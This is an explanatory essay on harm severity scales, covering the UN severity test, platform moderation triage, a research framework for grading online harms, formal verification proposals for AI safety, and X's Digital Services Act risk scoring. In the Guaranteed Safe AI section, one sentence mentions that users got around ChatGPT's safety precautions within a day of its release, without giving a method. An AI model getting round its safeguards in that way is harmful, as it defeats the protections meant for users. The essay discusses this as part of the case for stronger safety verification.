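# Harm severity scales in trust and safety and AI risk assessment

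## What is a harm severity scale, and what would it mean to verify one?

A harm severity scale is an ordered set of levels, such as "low" to "critical", for grading how bad a harm is. Trust and safety teams, the staff who enforce the rules of online platforms, use these scales to decide which reports to handle first. Very large platforms use them in the yearly risk assessments required by the European Union's Digital Services Act, and AI developers grade the possible harms of their models similarly. Many of these harms are non-physical, meaning they involve no bodily injury but damage someone's mental health, relationships, income, privacy or autonomy, or damage an institution such as an election. People usually assign the level by judgement, because no instrument measures it.

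### One image, three grades

Suppose a man posts an intimate photograph of his former partner on a social media platform without her consent. She reports it the next morning, and the platform takes it down two days after he posted it. By then 400 people have viewed it, including some of her colleagues, and an unknown number have saved a copy. Most severity scales break down how bad this is into gravity, breadth and reversibility.

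Gravity is how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it. Few reviewers would grade it low in this case, because she has lost control of something private, people she works with have seen it, and she may fear who will see it next. But the grade also depends on consequences that a moderator who opens the report does not see. One woman might have a miserable month, while another might lose her job over the same picture or, in a family that punishes such things, her safety.

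Breadth is how many people the harm affects. The obvious count is one, since the 400 viewers are part of how the harm happens and are not its victims. A company assessing the risk from all such images on its service would count everyone depicted over a year, which might be thousands of people. So the grade for breadth depends on whether someone is grading one image or all such images on the service.

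Reversibility is how far the woman can return to her earlier situation. Deleting the post stops new views on that platform, but it does not remove the saved copies or make her colleagues forget, so most reviewers would call the harm hard to reverse. The single post has high gravity, the smallest possible breadth and low reversibility, and its overall severity depends on how someone combines the three.

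### The test in the UN Guiding Principles

The three-part test comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie drew up over six years and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles are not legally binding on companies. Under Principle 14, the effort expected of a company depends on how severe its effects on human rights are. According to the commentary, the severity of impacts "will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character". Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable.

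The official interpretive guide, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines scale as the gravity of the impact and scope as the number of people it affects or will affect. It defines irremediability as any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to their situation before the impact. Money counts only to the extent that it restores them, so a payment might make up for the woman's lost wages but not her lost privacy.

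Delay can make a harm harder to undo. The United Nations guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers who wait so long for a remedy that they move away to find other jobs, which makes it harder to reinstate them. With an intimate image, a delay of hours may be enough, because each new viewer can make a copy. Recital 87 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023), calls on very large platforms to process notices about such material rapidly and remove it without undue delay.

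Under the UN test, a harm needs only one of the three characteristics to count as severe, so the photograph can qualify although it harms one person. Severity is also relative. According to the commentary on Principle 24, it "is not an absolute concept" but depends on the other harms the same company has found. The United Nations designed the test to rank problems within one company, so "severe" may not mean the same at two companies. The company remains responsible for the problems it ranks lower. The guide advises managers to talk, where possible, to the people whose rights are at risk when ranking harms, and to consider whether a harm falls hardest on groups such as children or minorities.

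Sources use "scale" and "scope" differently, which can confuse anyone comparing them. X, formerly Twitter, based its method partly on the UN principles but swapped the two words, using "scope" for gravity and "scale" for how many people a harm reaches. "Scale" is also the ordinary word for the set of levels itself. Gravity, breadth and reversibility are safer terms because they let "scale" keep that ordinary meaning.

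### Levels, numbers and risk

What a grade can tell anyone depends on the type of scale behind it, and measurement theory distinguishes four.

A nominal scale sorts things into kinds without ranking them, as X does when it distinguishes physical, psychological, informational, economic and societal harm. An ordinal scale has ordered levels but no defined distance between them. X's five severity levels, from "very low" to "very high", are ordinal. "High" is worse than "moderate", but no one has established that the step between them is as large as the step from "low" to "moderate".

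An interval scale, such as calendar dates, has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. If the man posted the photograph on the 4th and the platform removed it on the 6th, the gap is two days, the same as between the 10th and the 12th, but it would be meaningless to call the 6th one and a half times the 4th. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so proportions also make sense. For example, four hundred viewers are twice as many as two hundred.

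Numeric labels can easily obscure which type of scale is being used. If a company labels its ordinal levels 1 to 5, a 4 looks like twice a 2, but the digits show only the order of the levels, which limits the arithmetic they allow. Converting a ratio quantity to an ordinal grade can also lose information. For example, if a company records the number of people a harm affects only as "low" or "moderate", nobody can recover the count from the grade.

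Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and likelihood is how probable or frequent it is. Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of the two (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025, *Risk of What?*). A common tool for combining them is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood levels along one side, severity levels along the other and a risk level in each cell. In the United Nations' guide, severity is the dominant factor, and low probability alone is not a reason to put off work on a severe harm. A company that uses a risk matrix could therefore rank the same harms differently from one that follows the UN guide.

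Risk assessments also distinguish inherent risk, the estimate before safeguards are counted, from residual risk, the estimate after. To grade the inherent risk of non-consensual images, assessors have to imagine the platform with no reporting form, no moderators and no software that recognises copies of a known picture. No one can observe that version, because the real platform runs with its safeguards on. The residual grade also depends on a judgement about how well the safeguards work, which can reduce likelihood or severity. A warning before upload may stop some people from posting, which lowers likelihood. Fast removal begins after the harm has started, so it can only limit severity.

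### World model, specification and verifier

People in this field use "verify" to mean different things. An auditor may mean checking that a company applied its scale as promised, while a researcher may mean testing whether two people agree when they grade the same photograph. Computer scientists often use the word more strictly, to mean proving that a system meets a precisely stated condition or proving a bound on the probability that it fails.

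In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed holding AI systems to that stricter standard. They argue that ordinary testing can miss a serious failure even when testers search hard. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

The proposal has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world.
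- A specification is a precise condition that separates acceptable effects from unacceptable ones.
- A verifier is a procedure that proves, or bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

In the paper's notation, the system follows a policy π, a rule that turns its observations so far into probabilities for its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns one or more probability distributions over what happens next. Several distributions can represent ignorance that a single one would hide. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a forbidden outcome never occurs. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. Setting the range is a social choice, and Dalrymple and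 colleagues would ideally have people decide such risk criteria by collective deliberation.

An AI system that handles reports of intimate images might have a world model containing the time of each report, the length of the queue and the chance that the system recognises the image. A specification could then require that the probability of a reported image staying visible for more than an hour be below 1 in 1,000. Every term in that specification corresponds to something in the model, so the verifier can calculate the probability. If the specification were instead "no user suffers severe humiliation", the verifier would have nothing to calculate, because the model has no variable for humiliation. Someone would have to add that variable and state how it depends on others, such as who saw the image and how long it stayed up.

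For this reason, a specification has to refer to variables in the world model, and the model has to be detailed enough to express the specification. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but the harm to the woman lies in what happens to her afterwards.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is a vague term, with borderline cases on which people disagree. As a starting point, they offer a definition based on a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. Every outcome gets a utility from 0 to 1, and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it led to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. The posting of the photograph fits this definition easily, once someone has supplied the utilities and the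 default. They concede that doing this in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". The definition also covers only whether harm occurred, while a severity grade requires some account of how much harm there was.

Any guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate. In a simple case from the paper, the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, so a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. But they do not expect models of social phenomena to be as rigorous as a model of a sensor can be. World models with formal guarantees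 are still a research goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as a priority and describes them as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents world models that are both learned and formally analysable as a vision for the next generation of agents.

### The comparison with bodily injury

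Engineers can already use physical measurements to estimate the probability of some injuries of a given grade. In a frontal crash test, a sensor in the dummy's thigh records the force F along the femur in kilonewtons. For a dummy the size of an average man, a July 2008 notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA uses the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(5.7949 − 0.5196F)), where P is the probability of an injury of grade 2 or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard ranking of injuries. A force of 5 kilonewtons gives about 4 per cent and 10 kilonewtons about 35 per cent. In one test at 35 miles per hour, NHTSA measured about 2.1 kilonewtons on the driver dummy's left femur, against a threshold of 10, which gives a risk below 1 per cent. Wang (2022), also at the agency, fitted injury curves that start from the crash's change in velocity instead. The injury grades are only ordinal, like the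 levels on a platform's severity scale, but the curve connects them to a measurable quantity. Its predictions can also be proved wrong. NHTSA passed over an older chest-injury curve partly because it did not adequately reflect the risk in real crashes.

Most non-physical harms have no such curve. Sensors can't record humiliation, and researchers can't ethically circulate people's intimate photographs to see how distress rises with the number of viewers. Fearnley and colleagues observe that physical harms are easier to identify and measure, which helps explain why safety engineering concentrated on them for decades. They want AI safety assessments to include psychological harm as well, partly because psychologists now have better assessment tools and more data on mental health. They don't extend this to systemic harms such as the erosion of democratic norms, whose effects are slow and indirect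 and depend on politics and economics as well as on the technology. On that view, we are much closer to a usable measure of distress than to one of damage to an election.

The photograph example raises a practical question about every scale of this kind. Could someone define "severe" precisely enough, in terms a world model contains, for a verifier to prove that a system keeps the probability of such harm below an agreed limit? Or does the grade only help human reviewers decide which case to look at first and how to respond?

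## How do platforms rank harms in everyday moderation?

When the woman reports the photograph, her report joins a queue that may also hold spam, insults and threats of suicide. The severity grade affects how soon someone looks at her report, what penalty the man receives and whether the platform contacts the police. Platforms also use severity to decide which material their software should search for before anyone reports it.

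Spam is frequent but mostly a nuisance, while the most severe harms are generally rarer, according to guidance from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Reviewers who took reports in order of arrival would therefore spend much of their day on minor cases.

### Which report comes first

Facebook and Instagram use software to put the most harmful content at the front of the queue for human review. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software ranks both the posts users report and the posts it detects itself by virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation. If it calculates that a post almost certainly breaks the rules, it may remove the post without human review.

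Meta later attached a question to each factor: how likely is the content to lead to harm, online or offline (severity), how quickly are people sharing it (virality), and how likely is it that the content breaks Meta's rules (likelihood of violating)?

These factors only partly match the UN test of gravity, breadth and reversibility. Virality is a forecast of breadth, but none of the three factors covers reversibility. The severity question is about how probable harm is, which risk assessors normally keep separate from how bad it would be. Suppose one post will almost certainly upset someone for an afternoon and another has a small chance of leading to a death. Read literally, the severity question would rank the first post higher. Meta's reviewers presumably don't work that way, since the company prioritizes content with the potential for offline harm. *How technology helps prioritize review*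 (January 2022) gives posts related to terrorism and suicide as examples.

The photograph might rank low in such a queue. Four hundred views in two days is slow for a large platform, so its virality is low. On a service that allows adult nudity, software can't tell from the picture alone that she never agreed to its publication, so the estimated likelihood of violation could also be low until she reports it. The photograph's rank would then depend mostly on the severity grade. Meta gives no levels or weights for the three factors, so an outsider can't work out where it would rank.

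Meta has also run a queue for reviewing its own likely enforcement mistakes. According to a case summary from CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, software gives each post a priority score based on how sensitive the topic is, how likely enforcement is to be wrong, how many views the post might get and who shared it. Reviewers look at these posts only when they have capacity, so a wrongly flagged post from an obscure account may never be rechecked.

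### Penalties and the police

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, publishes a threshold for its heaviest penalties in *Severe Harm*, updated in September 2026. The definition includes harms that risk significant damage to users' physical or emotional well-being, and "the imminent, credible risk of severe harm", such as a threat to someone's life. The second part uses the term it defines, so a reviewer has to rely on Snap's examples, which include child sexual exploitation, terrorism, human trafficking and the promotion of dangerous drugs or weapons.

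Snap in effect uses a severity scale with two levels. When it identifies an activity on its severe-harm list, it removes the content and disables the account. In some cases it also informs the police or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child exploitation in the United States. For other violations, Snap's *Community Guidelines* allow milder responses, such as a warning or limits on who can see the content.

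Snap bans sharing intimate images without consent, but it is less clear whether the photograph reaches the upper level. The sexual offences on the severe-harm list include sextortion, which is threatening to release intimate images to force a victim to pay or comply. The list does not mention posting an adult's picture out of spite. Its examples are open-ended, so a reviewer could still treat the post as sexual abuse or as significant damage to her emotional well-being. Severe harm also includes "other illegal content and conduct", which would cover the photograph wherever posting it is a crime. Two reviewers could agree that the photograph is worse than an insult but disagree about closing the account.

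The decision to call the police depends more on urgency. Snap says it may refer information to law enforcement when it believes activity poses an imminent threat to human life. The photograph alone would rarely qualify. A relative's threat to kill the woman over it would make the case an emergency, but Snap would know about the threat only if she or someone else mentioned it.

The law requires companies to report child sexual exploitation to NCMEC. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million such reports in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Over 2 million concerned photos and videos, and at least 660,000 others concerned inappropriate interactions with children, which ranged from requests for images to cases where a child appeared to be in imminent danger. Whoever receives these reports has to triage them again.

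### What automated systems look for

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's automated filters would stop scanning for every violation of its rules and focus on "illegal and high-severity violations". Meta would act on lower-severity violations only after someone reported them. He also said the filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025) quotes the announcement.

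After this change, a harm's severity grade determined who had to notice it. Meta looks for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud itself, but relies on targets and bystanders to report less severe abuse. Relying on reports works poorly in a closed group whose members all approve of the abuse, because none of them has a reason to complain.

Meta acted on 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassing content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.9 million a year earlier, and removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that the hateful-conduct figure for Facebook was the lowest since 2018. But Meta had relaxed its hate speech rules in January, so some posts that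 once counted as violations no longer did.

Meta presented the change as a success, reporting in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States while the prevalence of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most areas. The digital rights organisation SMEX objected that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. This limited objection seems right, since a company that removes fewer posts has fewer chances to remove one wrongly, and a count of mistakes can't distinguish better judgement from less enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes made to reduce mistakes, and Meta took further measures to limit it.

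Meta still focuses on severe violations, but it has moved much more of the work to AI. In March, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that more advanced AI systems would take over more enforcement during the next few years. People would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta would switch to AI-first enforcement only where the technology had consistently outperformed its existing systems in tests.

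Citing the *Financial Times*, Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that by June 2026 large language models had already replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says its models make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. But employees told the *Guardian* in November that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams have half their former staff, as Dupré (2026) summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

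Both accounts could be accurate, because an average error rate does not show how bad the remaining errors are. Wallace describes two cases involving Meta. On 17 October 2026, the company suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action. The same suspension on an ordinary day would have mattered far less. In Brazil, the president's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts before an election. Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This measure prioritizes mistakes for review according to whom they affect and when.

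Meta's published statistics don't show how serious its enforcement mistakes are, so they don't distinguish removing a holiday picture from silencing a campaign. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts Meta's enforcement precision for the first half of 2026 at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. If precision means the share of enforcement actions that were correct, roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content produced in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because most posts never face enforcement.

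Even the measured prevalence of violations depends on how reviewers label content. Adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributed the increase to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples.

### From kinds of harm to degrees of harm

Before a platform can rank harms, it needs names for them. In 2023 the World Economic Forum published a typology (a list of named categories) of online harms, with headings such as "hate and discrimination" and "invasion of privacy". In *Digital harms*, Harris, Henry and colleagues call for a shared global taxonomy of problems including scams, deepfakes, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and image-based abuse. Shared names would help platforms and governments count the same things. A moderator can use them to label a photograph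 as image-based abuse, but the label does not show whether to handle it before a scam.

In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied how people decide what makes one harm worse than another. Over ten months they interviewed 40 experts and 12 ordinary social media users. Most of the experts worked on content moderation, 15 of them at a large North American technology company and 16 at a consulting company in South Asia. The others included academics and a law enforcement officer. Facebook paid for part of the research.

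During the interview, each participant sorted 20 cards from most to least severe, with ties allowed, and explained their choices. The researchers had condensed 66 rules from eleven large platforms into the 20 categories, such as "Animal Abuse" and "Hate Speech". The cards carried short written examples because the researchers thought showing real material would be unethical, and some of that material is illegal to possess. They built their framework from the participants' reasons and did not publish a ranking of the cards.

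The framework has four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational and financial. Relational harm means damage to someone's reputation or relationships. One event can cause several types, as when the photograph distresses the woman, changes how her colleagues treat her and leads to her losing a job. Most participants thought physical harm could be the most severe, but the researchers do not place the types in a fixed order.

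They then describe eight dimensions that raise or lower the grade:

| Dimension | What it covers | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Whether the judge thinks about the person causing the harm, someone who sees it or its target | Participants usually thought the target suffered most |
| Intent | Whether the harm looks deliberate | Harmless intent lowered the grade of mild cases, but counted for less in grave ones |
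| Agency | Whether the person harmed had a choice | Less choice meant a higher grade |
| Experience | What the judge has lived through | Bad experience of a harm tended to raise its grade |
| Scale | How many people a harm affects at once, or how many people attack one target | Larger numbers raised the grade |
| Urgency | How quickly someone has to act | More urgency meant a higher grade |
| Vulnerability | How exposed the target is to harm | Participants graded harm to children highest of all |
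| Sphere | Whether the harm happens in public or in private | Participants disagreed about the direction |

Scheuerman and colleagues use "scale" mostly to mean breadth, but the term also covers a hundred strangers insulting one woman. How common a harm was on the platform did not affect its ranking, so child exploitation, though rare, still ranked above everyday spam. On sphere, one participant thought private sextortion was especially dangerous because victims don't know whom to tell, while another said that threats kept her and many people she knew from taking part in the more public online networks. The researchers also discuss the medium of the content, although they leave it out of their list of eight. More than half of the participants thought images and video were worse than text, and one who had worked with moderators considered live video of abuse the worst.

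The list omits reversibility, although it is one of the three criteria in the UN test. One user pointed out that a picture of a child stays on the internet whatever the parents meant by posting it, but the researchers treat this as a point about intent. The list also omits legality. Even participants with legal expertise did not think that breaking the law made a harm worse in itself, and most participants saw little harm in marijuana, although the platforms ban its sale. Snap's guidelines, by contrast, list illegal conduct among severe harms.

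One dimension can raise a grade while another lowers it. A participant who thinks about urgency may give a high grade to a post that encourages eating disorders, because a viewer could be in physical danger. One who thinks about agency may grade it lower, because the viewer still decides whether to act on it. On average, ordinary users graded this category lower than the industry experts did. The researchers suggest that the experts may have learned more through their work about the effects of such posts, but they did not test this.

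People can grade the same harm differently even when they all focus on agency. One participant gave non-consensual sexual images a low severity grade because, if it happened to him, he would blame himself for having shared the pictures. Another stressed that the person depicted never agreed to publication. The first was considering the choice to send a picture to a partner, while the second was considering the choice to let others see it. A moderator's grade would also depend on which choice she considered.

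Participants often gave more weight to how vulnerable the victims were than to how many people were harmed. Most placed direct harm to individual children above coordinated attacks on many adults. But the framework has no general rule for settling such conflicts, and Scheuerman and colleagues say they cannot show how much worse one harm is than another. Their evidence is good for learning what people consider when they grade a harm, but weaker on how common each view is, because the sample was small and mostly made up of moderation and policy staff. A separate survey in eight countries looked at how far the public agrees.

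### What a triage scale needs

Police dispatchers can prioritize emergencies without knowing how much worse one is than another. Scheuerman and colleagues describe the priority codes that US police forces use, in which 1 usually means cases such as shootings and violent felonies in progress. Officers respond to those calls immediately, and calls with higher numbers wait.

A moderation queue can work the same way. Suppose a platform grades a suicide threat 3, the photograph 2 and a fake account 1. If it relabelled the levels 1,000, 50 and 1, reviewers would still open the reports in the same order. So an ordinal scale is enough if staff can tell its levels apart quickly and few cases reach the top. A "critical" grade would help little if half of all reports received it. The platform also needs a rule for ties, such as taking the fastest-spreading post first.

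Ranking errors matter most at the top of the scale. Swapping two minor cases has little effect, but if a suicide threat is ranked among fake accounts, a reviewer may read it too late.

Ranking harms by severity isn't enough when a platform has to weigh severity against other factors. Suppose the photograph is more severe than a false rumour about a local shopkeeper, but the rumour is spreading twenty times as fast. If the platform always puts severity first and uses virality only to break ties, it needs only the order of the severity levels. If it adds up points for each factor instead, the distance between levels also affects which report comes first. A similar problem arises when a reviewer could spend an hour on either one complicated severe case or thirty moderate ones. A queue ordered strictly by severity always puts the severe case first, however many people are waiting.

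Planning raises the same difficulty before any reports come in. TSPA describes product risk assessments in which engineers, lawyers and safety staff consider how a new feature could cause harm, usually before its launch. They assess how severe and likely a harm is, how many people it could reach and how often it could recur. Private messaging or access by children raises the risk, and an approaching election can change it. The team then chooses safeguards based on impact, cost and effort. To decide whether a warning screen for intimate images deserves more engineers than a better spam filter, the team needs some idea of how much harm each would prevent. The order of the severity levels doesn't provide that. Companies that produce yearly risk scores under the Digital Services Act face this problem across a whole platform.

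## How do companies score severity under the EU Digital Services Act?

The Digital Services Act requires companies to consider severity but lets them design their own scales, which vary considerably from company to company. In their yearly risk assessments, companies have to grade whole categories of harm, such as terrorist content or damage to elections, rather than individual items in a moderation queue. They then have to judge how much their safeguards reduce each harm.

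### What the law requires

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These companies must identify, analyse and assess systemic risks at least once a year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists four groups of risk:

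- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Under Article 34, the assessment must consider the "severity and probability" of the risks. Recital 79, in the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that companies look at whether an effect could reach many people, whether it could be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. These factors correspond to breadth and reversibility in the UN test. The recital doesn't mention gravity separately, although severity seems hard to judge without it.

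Neither passage sets out levels, a threshold above which a risk counts as severe, or a formula for combining severity with probability. The Act also does not define "systemic risk". A company can therefore satisfy the wording with three levels or five, with or without numbers. The grade matters because Article 35 requires safeguards that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and a company that grades a risk as low can argue that a modest safeguard is proportionate. Recital 90 offers some protection against convenient grading, since under it, companies should use the best available evidence and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. For intimate images, those groups would include people whose pictures someone has shared without their consent.

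National regulators work together on the European Board for Digital Services, through which they could make the grades easier to compare. Each year the Board must publish a report, in cooperation with the European Commission, on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. Its second report, dated 1 July 2026, draws on published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). The Board calls risks to minors "amongst the most prominent and recurrent", but it does not rank the risks and discusses them in the order Article 34 lists them. On illegal products, for example, it quotes Booking.com, Apple and Temu on how people might misuse their services, but it leaves out the severity grades the companies assigned. The Board also says that nothing in the report is guidance on complying with the law, and it declines to single out any safeguard as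 good practice.

The Board took the same approach in its first report, published in November 2025. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a paper from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, Watolla (2026) calls that report largely a descriptive compilation. She objects that the Board did not examine which risks occur more often, or how they vary between services and countries. Readers also can't trace most of the report's claims to particular sources. She wants the Board to study how companies assess risks as well as which risks they name.

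One of Watolla's criticisms seems mistaken. The European Board for Digital Services wrote that it does not present "an overview of risks that would have materialised", and she concludes from this that it left out foreseeable harms. The phrase is awkward, but it more naturally means harms that have already happened. The Board repeats it in the second report directly after explaining that a risk of harm differs from actual harm.

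Her main criticism is fair, but the Board could not fix the problem just by collecting the companies' grades in a table, because one company's "high" may correspond to another's "medium". X's first assessment illustrates this, as the company published its levels, its weights and the score for every risk.

### X's method, step by step

In 2023, X divided the four groups in the Act into 15 risks. The photograph of the woman in the running example falls under "gender-based violence and illegal pornographic content", which covers intimate images shared without consent. X graded the gravity, breadth and reversibility of each risk from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. It then combined the three grades, giving gravity half of the weight and reversibility a tenth.

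| Level | Gravity (50%) | Breadth (40%) | Reversibility (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | A negligible number of users | A remedy will restore the earlier situation |
| 2 | Low | A minor number of users | A remedy is likely to restore it |
| 3 | Moderate | A moderate number of users | A remedy may help to restore it |
| 4 | High | A high number of users | A remedy can rarely restore it |
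| 5 | Very high | Most users of the platform | A remedy cannot restore it |

These definitions leave nearly all the judgement to the person grading. X defines high gravity as "high gravity of any harm, especially physical and/or psychological harm", which is circular. It gives no numbers for breadth, although it knew that about 61 million logged-in people in the EU used the service in an average month. A grader can't tell whether 50,000 victims would count as minor or moderate.

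The word "especially" also affects the score, because X treats serious physical or psychological harm as worse than other kinds. A grader would therefore tend to give a leak of bank details or a campaign of election rumours a lower starting score, unless it might also injure or distress people.

For gender-based violence, X graded all three components 4, so the weighted average is also 4, or "high" severity. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

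| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 | 4, high |
| Inherent risk | Severity 4 × probability 4 | 16, high |
| Conversion to a five-point scale | Scores from 15 to 19 become 4 | 4, high |
| Residual risk | Inherent risk 4 × control score 3 | 12, medium |

X scores probability by how soon an incident might occur: 1 means within a year, 2 within six months, 3 within a month, 4 within two weeks, and 5 within days or every day. It scored the probability of gender-based violence as 4, or "likely".

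X multiplies severity by probability to get an inherent risk score between 1 and 25. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 15 to 19 high, 10 to 14 medium, 5 to 9 low, and below 5 negligible. X then converts these bands into numbers, from 5 for critical to 1 for negligible, to combine them with a score for its safeguards.

The control score runs from 1 for "optimised" safeguards to 5 for "weak" ones. X gave its safeguards against gender-based violence a 3, or "defined", which means they are documented, formalised and repeatable. Multiplying 4 by 3 gives a residual risk of 12, which X calls medium. Residual risk uses the same bands as inherent risk.

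X applied the same steps to the other 14 risks. Before accounting for safeguards, it rated three of the 15 risks critical, eight high and four medium. After accounting for safeguards, it rated terrorist content and harm to elections high, eight risks medium and five low.

### What the weights do to severity

X does not explain how it rounds the weighted averages. Rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up, reproduces the printed severity for 14 of the 15 risks. For the other risk, human dignity and non-discrimination, X printed a severity of 4 but used 3 in the multiplication and in its summary table, so the 4 is probably a misprint.

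Reversibility has a weight of 10 per cent, so it rarely changes the outcome. Moving a harm from fully reversible to completely irreversible adds only 0.4 to its severity, which changes the rounded score only when the average is close to a rounding point.

Breadth has a much larger effect. Suppose a harm has the highest gravity and is irreversible, but reaches a negligible number of people. Its severity is 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.4, which rounds to 3, or "moderate". No harm that reaches so few people can score higher. Under the UN test, which X cites as a source for its weights, either gravity or irreversibility alone would make this harm severe.

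X designed the method for platform-wide risks, so the company would not normally use it to grade a single photograph. But some platform-wide risks also have few victims. If a feature helped stalkers find a few dozen people in hiding, the formula would rate the danger as moderate, even if some of those people could die.

X gave the sale of illegal products and services a 5 for gravity and child sexual abuse material a 4, although elsewhere in the same report it describes the gravity of child sexual abuse material as very high. The abuse material still gets the higher severity score because its grades of 5 for breadth and reversibility bring its average to 4.5, which rounds up to 5, while illegal products and services average 4.4, which rounds down to 4.

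The breadth grade for child sexual abuse material is also hard to interpret. X gave it a 5, which X defines as harm that affects most users of the platform. The published scores don't show whether X imagined a service with no safeguards, where such material would spread freely, or used the top grade simply to signal alarm.

### What the grid does to risk

X multiplies severity by probability, but rates any risk with the highest severity as at least "high". Without this rule, an extremely severe but very unlikely crisis, such as an outbreak of mass violence, would fall in the low band with a score of 5 × 1 = 5.

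Because of this override, the same score can have two labels. Copyright infringement happens every day but has low severity, so it scores 5 × 2 = 10 and counts as medium. A disaster of the highest severity that might happen within six months also scores 10, but X calls it high. The override makes sense and brings the method closer to the UN guide, which gives severity more weight than likelihood.

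But the override applies only to the highest level of severity. A harm of "high" severity, one level down, that might occur once a year scores 4 × 1 = 4 and counts as negligible. X describes a negligible risk as having very low impact on very few people, which can't be true of a harm it has graded as highly severe. X's scorecard treats each band as if the score measured only severity, when it also includes probability.

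X's results contain the opposite mismatch. X graded copyright infringement as low in gravity, low in breadth and likely to be reversible, but its inherent risk was rated medium because it happens daily. The scorecard describes a medium risk as having a moderate gravity of harm for a moderate number of people.

It is also unclear how X should treat the override at the next step. If a disaster scores 10 but is labeled "high", X could convert it to 3 based on the score or to 4 based on the label. The question didn't come up in 2023 because the two risks with the highest severity, terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, also had the highest probability.

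The second grid combines the converted inherent risk with the control score:

| Inherent risk | Optimised (1) | Managed (2) | Defined (3) | Ad hoc (4) | Weak (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (5) | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| High (4) | Negligible | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium (3) | Negligible | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Low (2) | Negligible | Negligible | Low | Low | Medium |
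| Negligible (1) | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Low |

The grid has no override, so a critical risk with optimised safeguards always scores low, whatever the harm is. If X decided that its safeguards against terrorist content were optimised, the residual risk would be 5 × 1 = 5, even if a few videos still got through and inspired an attack.

In X's scoring, weak safeguards raise every risk level below critical by one, while ad hoc safeguards leave every level unchanged. For example, a low inherent risk with weak safeguards scores 2 × 5 = 10, which is medium. This is strange because an incomplete safeguard should normally reduce the risk a little or do nothing. A safeguard can occasionally cause harm, such as when abusers file false reports to silence their victims, but X uses "weak" to mean incomplete, informal and inconsistent.

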